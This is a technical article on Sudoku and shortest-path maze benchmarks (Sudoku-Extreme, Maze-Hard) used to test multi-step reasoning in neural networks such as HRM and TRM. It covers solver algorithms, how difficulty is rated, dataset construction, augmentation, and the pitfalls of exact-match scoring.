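# Sudoku and Shortest-Path Mazes as Tests of Reasoning in Neural Networks

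## Sudoku and mazes as tests of machine reasoning

Sudoku is a number puzzle on a 9×9 grid. In a shortest-path maze, the solver looks for the route from start to goal that takes the fewest moves through a grid of walls and open cells. Researchers use both puzzles to test whether neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions, can carry out a long chain of steps in which each depends on the ones before it. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) already used Sudoku this way. Much of the work since 2025 uses two test sets from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025): Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard Sudokus, and Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes with long solutions.

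### Sudoku as a set of constraints

A Sudoku starts with digits, called clues, in some of its cells. The solver fills the rest so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. A proper puzzle has only one solution, which requires at least 17 clues.

Norvig (2006), in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle*, calls each row, column or box a "unit", which gives 27 units over 81 cells. Each cell belongs to three units and shares them with 20 other cells, its peers: eight in its row, eight in its column, and the four cells of its box that lie in neither. Multiplying 81 by 20 counts every pair of peers twice, so the grid has 81 × 20 / 2 = 810 pairs of cells that may not hold the same digit. With nine digits, that makes 7,290 prohibitions, such as "not a 4 here and a 4 there". *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) recovered all 7,290 by checking which pairs of filled cells never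 occur in 1,000 solutions, along with three false prohibitions for pairs that were missing only by chance.

Norvig's solver keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell and applies two rules. If a cell has one possible digit left, the solver deletes that digit from the lists of the cell's peers. If only one cell in a unit can still take some digit, the solver puts the digit there. Each change may trigger others, and this process is called propagation. Below are the bottom three rows of a hard puzzle from his essay, with rows lettered A to I. Upright digits are clues, and propagation supplied the ones in italics.

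| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **G** | | | | 6 | | 3 | | 7 | |
| **H** | 5 | | *3* | 2 | | *1* | ? | | |
| **I** | 1 | | 4 | | | | | | |

The 3 in the bottom-left box must go at H3. Row G already has a 3, which rules out G1, G2 and G3. Column 2 has a 3 at B2, which rules out H2 and I2. Clues occupy H1, I1 and I3, so only H3 is left. Similar reasoning places a 1 at H6.

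The row of cell H7 contains 5, 3, 2 and 1, its box contains a 7, and its column contains an 8 and a 4. That leaves 6 and 9, and neither rule determines which is correct. Propagation stalls on this puzzle with 61 cells still open.

At that point the solver has to guess. If it tries 9 at H7 and propagates again, it soon reaches a contradiction, meaning a cell with no possible digit or a digit with no possible place. It then undoes the guess, which is called backtracking, and 6 is the only digit left for H7. Norvig's program guesses in the cell with the fewest candidates, because a guess between two digits is wrong half the time, while a guess among seven is wrong six times in seven. The candidates left in this puzzle allow about 4.6 × 10³⁸ combinations, but the program examined only 25 positions, guessing in nine cells and settling the rest by propagation.

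An easy puzzle in the same essay can be solved without guessing, because the two rules fill the whole grid. But whether a puzzle needs guessing depends on how many rules the solver knows. For example, if two cells in a unit each allow only 2 and 6, no other cell in that unit can be a 2 or a 6. A program with this extra rule will sometimes avoid a guess that Norvig's has to make. Human players know dozens of such techniques. *PUZZLES* (2024), a benchmark for learning programs, grades its Sudokus by the techniques they require. The easy ones need only a search for the single place where a digit fits, while harder ones may need long "forcing chains" of implications.

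### Mazes and breadth-first search

In the mazes researchers use, a move goes from an open cell to an open neighbour above, below, left or right. The standard way to find a shortest path is breadth-first search, which visits open cells in order of their distance from the start. In this small maze, the start is at the top left, the goal is at the bottom right, and # marks a wall.

```
0  1  2  3  4
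1  #  #  #  5
2  3  4  #  6
3  #  5  6  7
```

The search writes 0 on the start, then 1 on each open neighbour of the start, then 2 on each unmarked open neighbour of a 1, and so on. The numbers spread one cell per step in every open direction and reach the goal on step 7, so no route is shorter than seven moves. To recover a route, the program walks back from the goal, each time stepping to a neighbour whose number is one lower. Here the goal has two neighbours marked 6, so the maze has two shortest paths. The 3 in the bottom left corner is a dead end, where the numbers stop spreading and the search has nothing to undo.

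The search handles each cell once, so on an ordinary computer its running time grows in proportion to the number of cells. On parallel hardware that advances the entire front at once, the number of steps equals the length of the path. For this reason, Wang and colleagues rate a maze's difficulty by the length of its shortest path.

Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, proved that Sudoku, which they call by its older name Number Place, is NP-complete when generalized to grids of any size. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method of finding one whose running time stays within a fixed power of the puzzle's size. Such a method could also be used to solve every other problem in the class NP efficiently.

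The University of Oxford's *NP-completeness of SUDOKU* gives a short proof that Sudoku is NP-complete. It starts with a partly blank Latin square, an n×n grid in which every row and column must contain each number from 1 to n once. Completing such a square is an NP-complete problem. The proof copies each column of the square into the first column of one box along the top of an n²×n² Sudoku, then fills all the other cells, so the only blanks are those from the Latin square. A 4×4 square becomes a 16×16 Sudoku. Any fast method for solving large Sudokus would therefore also complete Latin squares quickly.

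Yato and Seta proved a stronger result, ASP-completeness. *ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025) explains that, as a consequence, finding another solution remains NP-complete even when one is already known. Guaranteeing that a puzzle has only one solution is therefore, in general, as hard as solving it.

A 9×9 Sudoku is not hard for a computer. Norvig's program solved each of 95 hard puzzles in under a fifth of a second. Even at this size, though, Sudoku and mazes require different kinds of work. Solving a maze takes many steps in a row, none of which needs correcting. A hard Sudoku may force a solver to try a digit, work out what follows and then undo it, so a network might do well on one of these puzzles and badly on the other.

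### Why researchers use these two puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested language models on four other puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, but their reasons for using puzzles apply equally to Sudoku and mazes. The solver needs no knowledge of the world beyond the stated rules, the experimenter can make the puzzles gradually harder, and a program can check every answer exactly. New puzzles also avoid contamination, in which test questions, such as published mathematics problems, may already be in a model's training data. There are about 6.67 × 10²¹ filled Sudoku grids from which to make new puzzles. *PUZZLES* adds that an experimenter who controls size can train a program on small instances and test it on larger ones.

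These puzzles also seem to need many steps of computation, unlike some other reasoning tests. Palm and colleagues found that their network could answer all 20 task types in bAbI, a question-answering test whose hardest questions combine three facts, in a single step. Even easy Sudokus with 33 clues took the network about ten steps.

Good algorithms for both puzzles have existed for decades. They give researchers a measure of how much work an instance takes that doesn't depend on the network, such as the number of backtracks or the length of the path. They also make neural networks unnecessary for solving a Sudoku. Palm and colleagues say that hand-written solvers are better in every respect except that they cannot be trained as part of a larger network. Researchers use the puzzles to study whether a network can learn a working procedure from examples alone.

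### From grid to network and back

Wang and colleagues flatten each grid into a sequence the network can take as input, with 81 symbols for a Sudoku and 900 for a 30×30 maze. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses ten symbols for Sudoku, with 0 for an empty cell and 1 to 9 for the digits. A maze needs symbols for wall, open cell, start and goal, plus one in the answer for cells on the path. The network converts each symbol to a list of numbers, computes from these lists the probability of every possible symbol in each cell, and takes the most probable one as its answer for that cell. The output has the same length as the input, and the network produces it all at once, whereas a language model writes its answer one piece at a time. The network trains on pairs of puzzles and solutions, without worked steps.

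In direct prediction, a network passes the grid through a fixed stack of layers once, and its output is final. The direct-prediction baseline of Wang and colleagues is an eight-layer Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each layer lets every cell draw on information from all the others.

A recurrent network applies the same layers again and again to refine an internal state. The version of Palm and colleagues follows the Sudoku rules closely. Every cell $j$ has a state $h_j$, and at each step the network computes

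$$m_j = \sum_{i \in \text{peers}(j)} f(h_i, h_j), \qquad h_j \leftarrow g(h_j, x_j, m_j)$$

where $x_j$ encodes the cell's position and its clue, if it has one. The functions $f$ and $g$ are small learned networks that stay the same at every step. A cell that holds a 7 can in this way affect its 20 peers, much as in propagation, and their changed states affect others on the next step. Trained with 32 steps, the network solved 94.1% of Sudokus with 17 clues, and 96.6% when the researchers let it run for 64. A version limited to a single step solved none.

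Newer recurrent networks do not have the list of peers built in and must learn which cells constrain each other. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes one of the simplest, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It works with the puzzle $x$, a current answer $y$ and a scratch state $z$. The network updates $z$ six times using all three, then updates $y$ once using $y$ and $z$. It runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. Each update passes through the same two layers, so a round applies 42 layers and a full run applies 672. The current answer may be a complete but wrong grid, which later rounds can correct.

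On Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard, with 1,000 training puzzles each, direct prediction scored 0% on both. Wang and colleagues' recurrent network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), reached 55.0% on the Sudokus and 74.5% on the mazes, and the best versions of TRM reached 87.4% and 85.3%. *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.17% and 0% for its own plain Transformer.

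Wang and colleagues' direct-prediction Transformer solved 16.9% of the test Sudokus when they trained it on 3.8 million puzzles instead of 1,000. That is still a poor score, but it shows that the gap between the two kinds of network depends partly on how much data they get. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the zeros that no single-pass model can solve such tasks, whatever its capacity.

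The TRM results also support the suspicion that the two puzzles require different things. One version of TRM replaces the Transformer's flexible exchange of information between cells with a fixed, learned set of connections between grid positions. It scored 87.4% on Sudoku and 0% on Maze-Hard. The version that kept the flexible exchange scored 74.7% on Sudoku and 85.3% on Maze-Hard.

### Scoring whole puzzles

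All these percentages are exact-match accuracy, the share of puzzles in which every output cell equals the stored answer. Palm and colleagues gave no partial credit for individual digits, and *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) scores the full Sudoku-Extreme test set the same way. If a network gets each cell right with probability $p$, and its errors in different cells are independent, it gets a whole grid of $n$ cells right with probability $p^n$, which can be much lower than $p$.

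| Accuracy per cell | Whole Sudokus (81 cells) | Whole 30×30 mazes (900 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44% | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 92% | 41% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 91% |

Real errors are not independent. A misplaced 6 in a Sudoku usually displaces another digit, so mistakes cluster in the same grids, and a network will complete more whole puzzles than the table suggests. Even so, a modest gain in per-cell accuracy can produce a large jump in the share of puzzles solved, and a network that gets most cells right can still score zero.

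Scoring cell by cell would be misleading in the other direction. On a maze whose shortest path has 111 moves, a network that copied the maze and drew no path would get 790 of the 900 cells right, or 88%. Exact match gives that network no credit, but it can mark a correct path wrong when a maze has two shortest paths, like the small one above, because the stored answer can match only one of them.

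Wang and colleagues argue that a high score under such marking shows multi-step reasoning, because the network must complete a long chain of dependent steps without a mistake. Another view is that the score shows only that training has produced a solver for one puzzle, and perhaps an unreliable one, since *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM sometimes fails a Sudoku with a single empty cell.

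## How Sudoku test sets are collected and rated for difficulty

Researchers rate a Sudoku's difficulty mainly by its number of clues, the techniques a person needs to solve it, or the number of guesses a search program makes. These measures can give the same puzzle very different ratings. Sudoku-Extreme combines puzzles from easy and hard collections, rated by number of guesses.

### Clue counts

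*Matrix Shuffle-Exchange Networks for Hard 2D Tasks* (Ozoliņš, Freivalds and Šostaks, 2020) tests a network on Sudoku and describes puzzles with 17 clues as the hardest standard Sudokus, because no valid puzzle has fewer clues and adding clues makes a puzzle easier. Adding a clue does make a given puzzle easier, but a puzzle with 17 clues isn't necessarily harder than a different puzzle with 24.

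In *Nerd Sniped*, the documentation of a fast search program called tdoku, the programmer t-dillon examined a list of about 49,000 puzzles with 17 clues that Gordon Royle of the University of Western Australia maintains. Norvig's two propagation rules alone solve 45% of them, and only 0.07% offer no easy first step. This is because 17 clues can fix a single solution only if they overlap very little, each ruling out possibilities the others leave open, and such clues usually set off a long run of simple deductions. The 94.1% that Palm and colleagues' network scored on 17-clue puzzles is therefore less impressive than the clue count suggests.

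A high clue count is a better guide to difficulty than a low one. The most widely used Sudoku set in machine learning, from the competition site Kaggle, averages about 35 clues per puzzle, and good search programs solve all of its puzzles without guessing.

### Techniques that people use

*Sudoku as a Constraint Problem* (Simonis, 2005) treated human solving techniques such as "X-Wing" and "Swordfish" as stronger forms of propagation. In an X-Wing, a digit can go in only two places in each of two rows, and those places lie in the same two columns. The digit must then fill one of those places in each column, so the solver can cross it out everywhere else in both columns. A puzzle can be graded by the strongest rule it requires, as *PUZZLES* does. Simonis' own measure of difficulty correlated well with publishers' grades.

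Whether a solving step counts as a technique or a guess is partly a matter of convention. Henz and Truong's *SUDOKUSAT* sorts puzzles by which technique from automated logic solves them. One of these techniques, "failed literal" propagation, tries a digit and rules it out if it leads to a contradiction. In Norvig's program, the same step counts as a guess and a backtrack.

Pelánek (2014), in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, compared difficulty ratings with records of how people solved hundreds of puzzles on Sudoku websites. Ratings from a simple model that imitates a person applying propagation had a correlation of up to 0.88 with the human data. Combining several measures tuned to Sudoku raised this to 0.95. Pelánek found that a puzzle's difficulty depends on how hard its steps are and how much they depend on one another. If ten cells are ready to fill, a person needs to spot only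 one of them, but if each step allows only one more cell to be filled, the person has to find that cell every time.

Researchers also want a test of long reasoning to have steps that depend on each other, and a count of backtracks doesn't measure this. A puzzle that needs fifty deductions in strict order, with no guessing, is rated 0.

### Guesses by a search program

A computer can apply the third measure to millions of puzzles, but the result depends heavily on the program. t-dillon ran a simple program and three fast ones on several collections. The simple program goes through the empty cells in a fixed order and tries every digit that doesn't clash with one already placed. The fast programs also propagate between guesses. The table gives the average number of guesses per puzzle.

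| Collection | Simple program | Three fast programs |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, about 35 clues per puzzle | 54 | 0 |
| Royle's 17-clue puzzles | 22,231,849 | 1.0–1.8 |
| Magictour, 1,465 puzzles | 1,371,525 | 15–21 |
| Forum list of May 2019, over 2 million puzzles | 191,717 | 103–138 |
| Earlier forum list, 376 puzzles | 736,916 | 272–366 |

The 17-clue puzzles are by far the hardest for the simple program, over a hundred times harder than the 2019 forum list, but they are nearly trivial for the fast programs. The simple program lacks Norvig's second rule, which places a digit when a unit has only one spot left for it, and solving 17-clue puzzles relies on that rule.

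Small improvements to a program can greatly change a rating. On the Magictour puzzles, t-dillon cut the simple program's average from 1,371,525 guesses to 647 by having it guess first in the cells with the fewest candidates, as Norvig's program does. A later version averaged 12.7 guesses on the same puzzles. It adds Norvig's second rule and also deduces that if a digit's only remaining places in a row all lie in one box, the digit cannot go in that box's other two rows. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (2026) cites further work showing that solvers behave differently when the same rules are written in logically equivalent ways.

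Luck also affects the rating, because a program that happens to guess right has nothing to undo. The ratings in OpenML's *3-million-Sudoku-puzzles-with-ratings*, another collection for machine learning, reduce this effect by averaging the search depth over ten attempts at each puzzle. Wang and colleagues rated the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme by running tdoku and counting its backtracks, a term they use interchangeably with "guesses", and they describe no such averaging.

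Ratings of how hard a puzzle is for people agree only loosely with ratings of how hard it is for programs. About 49,000 puzzles on the 2019 forum list score above 11 on Sudoku Explainer, a program that grades puzzles by the techniques people use to solve them. The fast programs needed only about a fifth more guesses per puzzle on these than on the list as a whole.

### Random puzzles and forum lists

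Researchers who want a representative set of Sudokus have to generate it at random, which is difficult. A bottom-up generator adds random clues to an empty grid until only one solution remains. A top-down generator removes random clues from a full grid, putting one back whenever its removal would allow a second solution, until it reaches a minimal puzzle, one that needs every clue it has. In *Unbiased Statistics of a CSP* (2011), Berthier found a very strong bias in samples from such generators, with some kinds of puzzles turning up far more often than their share of all minimal puzzles. In a later book, *Pattern-Based Constraint Satisfaction and Logic Puzzles* (2013), Berthier credits a forum member called Red Ed with first suggesting the bias.

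Berthier's "controlled-bias" generator changes one step of the top-down method. When a removal would allow a second solution, the generator abandons the attempt and starts again from a new full grid. To arrive at a particular minimal puzzle with $n$ clues, it must therefore remove exactly the $81-n$ cells that the puzzle leaves empty, in any order. Every set of $81-n$ cells is equally likely, so the chance of reaching the puzzle from its full grid is one divided by the number of such sets. Writing $P(n)$ for this chance gives

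$$\frac{P(n+1)}{P(n)} = \frac{n+1}{81-n}$$

A given puzzle with 25 clues turns up 25/57 (about 0.44) times as often as a given puzzle with 24. The generator still favours puzzles with few clues, but by a known amount, so researchers can correct for it with weights. An ordinary top-down generator puts clues back, which creates extra ways to reach some puzzles but not others, and no simple formula corrects for that.

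Few puzzles in an unbiased sample are hard for a search program, so the hard ones in Sudoku-Extreme come from enthusiasts on the Enjoy Sudoku players' forum, who look for and collect them. A member called champagne maintains their list. According to sw-amt.ws' *potential hardest sudokus*, the list held 2,135,371 puzzles in May 2019 and 3,049,068 in the next release, with most of the increase coming from a single contributor.

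### How Sudoku-Extreme was built

Wang and colleagues pooled 1,149,158 easy puzzles from the Kaggle set, the 17-clue list and an unbiased random sample. The 17-clue list has only about 49,000 puzzles, so the other two must supply about 1.1 million. They took 3,104,157 hard puzzles from Magictour and two subsets of the forum's collections.

They then put 90% of the pool into a training set and 10% into a test set, and ensured that no test puzzle is a transformed version of a training puzzle. Swapping all the 1s with all the 2s, for example, gives a grid that looks new but has the same logic, so without this rule a network could be tested on puzzles equivalent to ones it trained on. As they describe it, though, the rule covers only exact equivalents. Two puzzles that share a solution and differ by a clue or two could still be divided between the training and test sets.

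The full training set has 3,831,994 puzzles and the test set has 422,786. For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 puzzles from the training set and used the whole test set.

### Whether anyone removed the easy puzzles

Some later papers describe Sudoku-Extreme as a set filtered to keep only puzzles above a difficulty cut-off. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, write that it keeps only puzzles with a human-solver rating of "extreme". Wang and colleagues filtered their mazes by path length but mention no such step for Sudoku, and their Sudoku ratings come from a program.

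The puzzle counts also rule out a difficulty cut, which would have made the released sets much smaller than the pool. The easy and hard collections add up to 4,253,315 puzzles, while the training and test sets together hold 4,254,780. The difference of 1,465 is exactly the size of the Magictour list, so Wang and colleagues probably left that list out of their total for the hard collections. Sapient AI, the company behind HRM, lists its public copy of the dataset at 4.25 million rows.

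The account imone, which also uploads Sapient's datasets, posted what appears to be the same data under an earlier name, *sudoku-hard-v2*, with training and test files in the same nine-to-one proportion. Its preview on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows each puzzle's source and rating. Ratings range from 0 to 465 over the whole set. In the previewed rows, puzzles from the unbiased sample are rated 0 to 5, a Kaggle puzzle is rated 0, and puzzles from the 2019 forum list are rated 4 to 105. Even a puzzle that enthusiasts list among the hardest can therefore require only four backtracks from a search program.

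About 27% of Sudoku-Extreme therefore comes from easy collections. The model card *SudokuDiT-Extreme-1k*, by tchauffi, allows a separate check. It reports a small network's accuracy overall and on test puzzles rated 2 or less, 3 to 9, and 10 or more, for four different numbers of attempts per puzzle. Each overall accuracy is the average of the three bands' accuracies, weighted by their shares of the test puzzles, so these figures imply shares of about 25%, 11% and 64%.

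### What an average of 22 backtracks hides

Wang and colleagues report a mean of 22 backtracks per puzzle for Sudoku-Extreme, but this is not typical of either the easy puzzles or the rest. If the easy 27% average between 0 and 2 backtracks, the other 73% must average about 30, and a few puzzles need hundreds.

A single accuracy figure for the whole test set has the same problem. A network that solved only the puzzles from the easy collections would score about 27%. Wang and colleagues' direct-prediction Transformer scored 16.9%, which could come entirely from the easy puzzles, and they note that it solved some of these. With one attempt per puzzle, tchauffi's network solved 75.2% of the puzzles in the lowest difficulty band and 3.9% of those in the highest. About 19 points of its 22.7% overall score came from the easiest quarter of the test. A score of 55% or 87% is too high to come from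 easy puzzles alone, but without a breakdown it doesn't show how many of the hardest puzzles a network can solve.

Wang and colleagues contrast their mean of 22 with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a set of handmade puzzles from the company Sakana AI (2025). Sakana AI describes the hardest puzzles as extremely difficult even for professional solvers. Both can be true, because a puzzle may require a deduction that people struggle to see but little guessing by a search program.

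Many Sudoku-Bench puzzles add rules to the standard ones, whereas *Tdoku* describes a program for conventional 9×9 puzzles and one variant with negative clues. The 0.45 presumably covers only the puzzles tdoku can read, so the comparison probably also leaves out much of Sudoku-Bench. The figures show that Sudoku-Extreme requires far more search than the puzzles Wang and colleagues measured, but they don't show that it is harder to reason about, and a person might well find Sudoku-Bench harder.

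### The 1,000 training puzzles

Wang and colleagues, and many after them, train their networks on far more than 1,000 Sudoku grids, although they emphasize that the networks learn from only 1,000 examples. As Rodrigues and Kang describe the procedure, it draws 1,000 puzzles uniformly at random, so about 270 should come from the easy collections. It then adds 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle, a practice called augmentation, which makes 1,000 × 1,001 = 1,001,000 grids.

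The train-test split guards against test puzzles that are transformed copies of training puzzles. One can relabel the digits in 9! = 362,880 ways, reorder the three bands (the horizontal strips of three boxes) and the three rows inside each band, do the same with the columns, and flip the grid along its diagonal. Together these operations give about 1.2 × 10¹² versions of a full grid, so the 6.67 × 10²¹ possible grids reduce to 5,472,730,538 essentially different ones, a count that Berthier cites. Wang and colleagues mention permutations of bands and digits.

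A copy adds no new logic, since a person who has solved the original can read off the answer, but it does teach the network something about the game. To make the copies, a programmer has to know from the rules which changes are safe. In the fragment of Norvig's puzzle shown earlier, swapping rows G and H leaves a valid Sudoku because both rows run through the same three boxes. Swapping rows G and A would usually repeat a digit within a box. In a Sudoku variant with an extra rule about sums, even relabeling the digits would spoil the puzzle.

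When tchauffi's network was trained on 1,000 puzzles with random transformations, it scored 22.7% on its first attempt. The same training run without transformations memorized the 1,000 puzzles and solved 0.1% of new ones. This network differs from HRM and TRM, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. For Sudoku, "1,000 examples" is accurate only as a count of different puzzles. For Maze-Hard, where Wang and colleagues used no augmentation, it is also the number of grids in the training set.

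## How maze test sets are generated and why only long paths are kept

Sudoku-Extreme is a collection of existing puzzles, but a short program can generate any number of mazes. Maze-Hard comes from such a program, with a filter that keeps only mazes whose shortest path is longer than 110 moves. These paths are so similar in length that researchers cannot use the set to measure how a network's accuracy changes with difficulty.

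### The generator

The program comes from Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, who trained Transformers at Meta to plan routes. To make a maze on an n×n grid, it takes these steps:

1. Turn a random 30–50% of the cells into walls.
2. Pick a random start and a random goal.
3. Look for a shortest path with A* search.
4. Keep the maze only if the path has at least n moves.
5. Reject the maze if the set already contains it.

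A* resembles breadth-first search but explores cells toward the goal first. For each cell it reaches, it adds the number of moves made so far to the distance left if there were no walls, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal. It always continues from the cell with the lowest total. The distance without walls is never more than the true number of moves left, so the first path A* completes is a shortest one.

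Step 4 removes mazes whose start and goal are close together. Two random cells on a 30×30 grid without walls are on average only 20 moves apart, so this step drops many mazes. Step 5 keeps test mazes out of the training set, which matters mainly for small grids because random 30×30 mazes practically never repeat.

Lehnert and colleagues made their mazes harder by enlarging the grid. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) lists the Lehnert group's results beside those of its own network, which is trained to fill in randomly hidden parts of the path. The table shows the share of mazes for which a network's path exactly matched the stored one.

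| Network and training | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehnert and colleagues, paths only, 15 million parameters | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| Lehnert and colleagues, paths only, 175 million parameters | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| Lehnert and colleagues, paths plus the steps of A*, 175 million parameters | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |
| Nolte and colleagues, hidden parts of paths, 8 million parameters | 98.5% | 95.2% | 85.5% |

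All four networks do well on small grids and differ only on larger ones. Testing at a single size would not have shown this.

### The cut at 110

Wang and colleagues kept the generator, fixed the grid at 30×30 and required the shortest path to be longer than 110 moves. They made 1,000 mazes each for training and testing. They point out that a plain Transformer with 175 million parameters scored below 20% on 30×30 mazes. Those mazes needed a path of only 30 moves, so Maze-Hard is much harder by path length. The scores are not directly comparable, though, because Lehnert and colleagues' networks write the path as a list of coordinates, one piece at a time, while HRM marks the path's cells on the grid all at once.

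Wang and colleagues rate mazes by path length because a parallel breadth-first search takes one step for every move on the path. A 111-move path takes 111 steps, and each step depends on the one before.

Other parallel methods need fewer steps. Suppose a program stores the distance between every two cells that are at most k moves apart. Any route of up to 2k moves can be split at a middle cell into two routes of at most k moves, so one round of combining routes doubles the range. Starting from neighbouring cells, seven rounds cover all routes of up to 128 moves. The program must track 900 × 900 = 810,000 pairs of cells, but a Transformer layer also compares every cell with every other. A network therefore doesn't have to advance one cell per layer, although this doesn't show that any trained network uses the doubling method.

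HRM seems to solve mazes quickly. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* tracked its successive answers on Maze-Hard and found that when HRM solved a maze, the solution nearly always appeared in the very early segments. A segment is one full pass, which the network can repeat many times. HRM's progress on Sudoku-Extreme was more complicated, and the paper suggests that mazes may simply be easier for neural networks. Although the cut at 110 guarantees a long path, finding that path may not require a long computation.

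### What the cut selects

The largest direct distance on a 30×30 grid is 58 moves, from one corner to the opposite one. Every path in Maze-Hard is nearly twice that long or more, so every path makes large detours. Each move changes the direct distance to the goal by exactly one, up or down. If a path has L moves and its start and goal are d moves apart, the number of moves that lead away from the goal is

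$$a = \frac{L-d}{2}$$

If a path has 111 moves, the distance d between start and goal, counted in rows plus columns, must be odd. So d is at most 57, and at least 27 of the moves lead away from the goal. A network that always moved toward the goal would fail every maze in the set. In the mazes of Lehnert and colleagues, a path can meet the 30-move minimum without any move away from the goal.

Most of the paths are barely longer than the 111-move minimum for inclusion. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) reports a mean length of 113.79, so at most 28% of the mazes can have a path of 121 moves or more. The true share is probably much smaller. If the number of mazes falls by the same factor with each extra move, that factor is about 0.74, and only about 5% of the mazes have paths of at least 121 moves.

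Nearly all the path lengths in Maze-Hard lie within about ten moves of each other, so researchers can't usefully plot accuracy against difficulty. They can do this with Sudoku-Extreme, where ratings run from 0 to 465 backtracks. Maze-Hard also has only 1,000 test mazes, which gives HRM's score of 74.5% a margin of error of about 3 points either way. For the 50 longest mazes alone, the margin would be about 12 points.

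A higher cutoff would not help much, because the generator rarely makes longer paths. If the same factor applied at longer path lengths, only about one in 200,000 of the mazes that now pass would pass a cutoff of 150.

About a quarter of the puzzles in Wang and colleagues' Sudoku-Extreme are easy, so a network can score well above zero without solving any hard ones. The filter prevents this in Maze-Hard, where a network that scores 74.5% has solved that share of mazes with paths of at least 111 moves. But the training mazes pass through the same filter, so a network never trains on a short path, and its score doesn't show whether it could solve a maze with a 40-move path.

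The paths cover only about 12% of the cells, so a network that draws no path can still get about 88% of the cells right. Wang and colleagues' training method averages the error over all the cells, so a network can greatly reduce its error by learning to copy the grid, before it learns anything about paths. The rest of the task is to pick out the path, which takes up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the open cells.

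Other researchers vary the difficulty in steps. For *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) built 110 maze images in nine groups, most of which isolate a single feature. One group keeps the walls at 25% while the grid grows from 5×5 to 13×13, and another keeps a 9×9 grid while the walls increase from 0% to 45%. At its medium reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 mazes in the first eight groups, but only four of the ten "ultra-hard" 20×20 mazes. Each group has only 8 to 16 mazes, but comparing them shows a drop in accuracy that would not be visible with a single difficulty cutoff.

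### Wall density and winding paths

The cut probably also affects how many walls the mazes have. Percolation theory describes grids in which each cell is open or blocked at random. On a very large grid with few walls, most open cells belong to one connected region that spans the grid. Above a certain share of walls, this region breaks into separate pockets.

*Sequential disruption of the shortest path in critical percolation* (2019) puts the percolation threshold for a square grid at 59.27% open cells, or 40.73% walls. *Random walk on a lattice in the presence of obstacles* (2019) simulates particles moving between obstacles and gives results that agree with this figure. Lehnert and colleagues' generator uses 30–50% walls, a range that includes the threshold.

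Long shortest paths are probably most common near the threshold, at around 41% walls. Large connected regions still exist there, but they are full of gaps and bottlenecks, so a route through them has to wind. With far fewer walls, a nearly direct route usually exists, and a direct route has at most 58 moves. With far more walls, the start is likely to lie in a small pocket, whereas a 111-move path needs a connected region of at least 112 cells. The filter should therefore favour mazes with about 40% walls, even though the generator draws wall densities from the whole range.

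This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues' description of Maze-Hard doesn't give the share of walls in the mazes they kept. The change from one region to many pockets is also gradual on a grid as small as 30×30. Anyone could test the inference by counting the walls in the 2,000 mazes Sapient AI has released.

Researchers already use thresholds of this kind to make hard logic problems. *Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) describes the practice for SAT, the problem of finding values for variables that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Random SAT problems take the most computation to solve at the ratio of conditions to variables where they change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable, so researchers generate problems near that ratio.

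According to the paper, the method is harder to apply to optimization problems, which have no clear line between solvable and unsolvable. Finding a shortest path is an optimization problem, but whether any path exists is a yes-or-no question, and the usual answer changes at the percolation threshold.

A wall density near the threshold is not enough to produce mazes like those in Maze-Hard. Rodríguez Salgado's ten ultra-hard mazes have 35–55% walls. Their generator can go past the threshold without cutting off the route because it checks that the goal is still reachable after adding each wall. But their shortest paths have only 28 to 42 moves, on a grid whose largest direct distance is 38. The longest path is about 1.1 times that distance, compared with at least 1.9 times in Maze-Hard, where most of the extra winding comes from the filter for long paths.

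### Mazes without loops

Scattering walls at random leaves loops, so many of the mazes in Maze-Hard have several shortest paths. A depth-first-search generator makes mazes without loops. It starts with a wall between every two neighbouring cells, steps from a random cell to a random unvisited neighbour, and removes the wall between them. When it has no unvisited neighbour, it backtracks to the most recent cell that has one. Once it has visited every cell, exactly one route joins any two cells. Nolte and colleagues made such mazes with a software library that Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues have since published in *maze-dataset* (2025).

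Nolte and colleagues found that depth-first-search mazes had longer solutions than mazes from Lehnert and colleagues' generator at every grid size they compared. But on 30×30 grids, their network solved 93.8% of the depth-first-search mazes and only 85.5% of the others. The comparison is imperfect, because the network received the two kinds of maze in different text formats, and the scoring counted an equally short alternative route as wrong. Still, it does not support the idea that a longer path makes a maze harder for a network.

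*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) describes dead-end filling, another way to solve a maze without loops. It repeatedly removes every cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until only the path remains. If a program removes all the current dead ends in each round, the number of rounds depends on the side branches, not on the length of the path. A maze with a 150-move path and short side branches would take only a few rounds, while parallel breadth-first search would take 150 waves.

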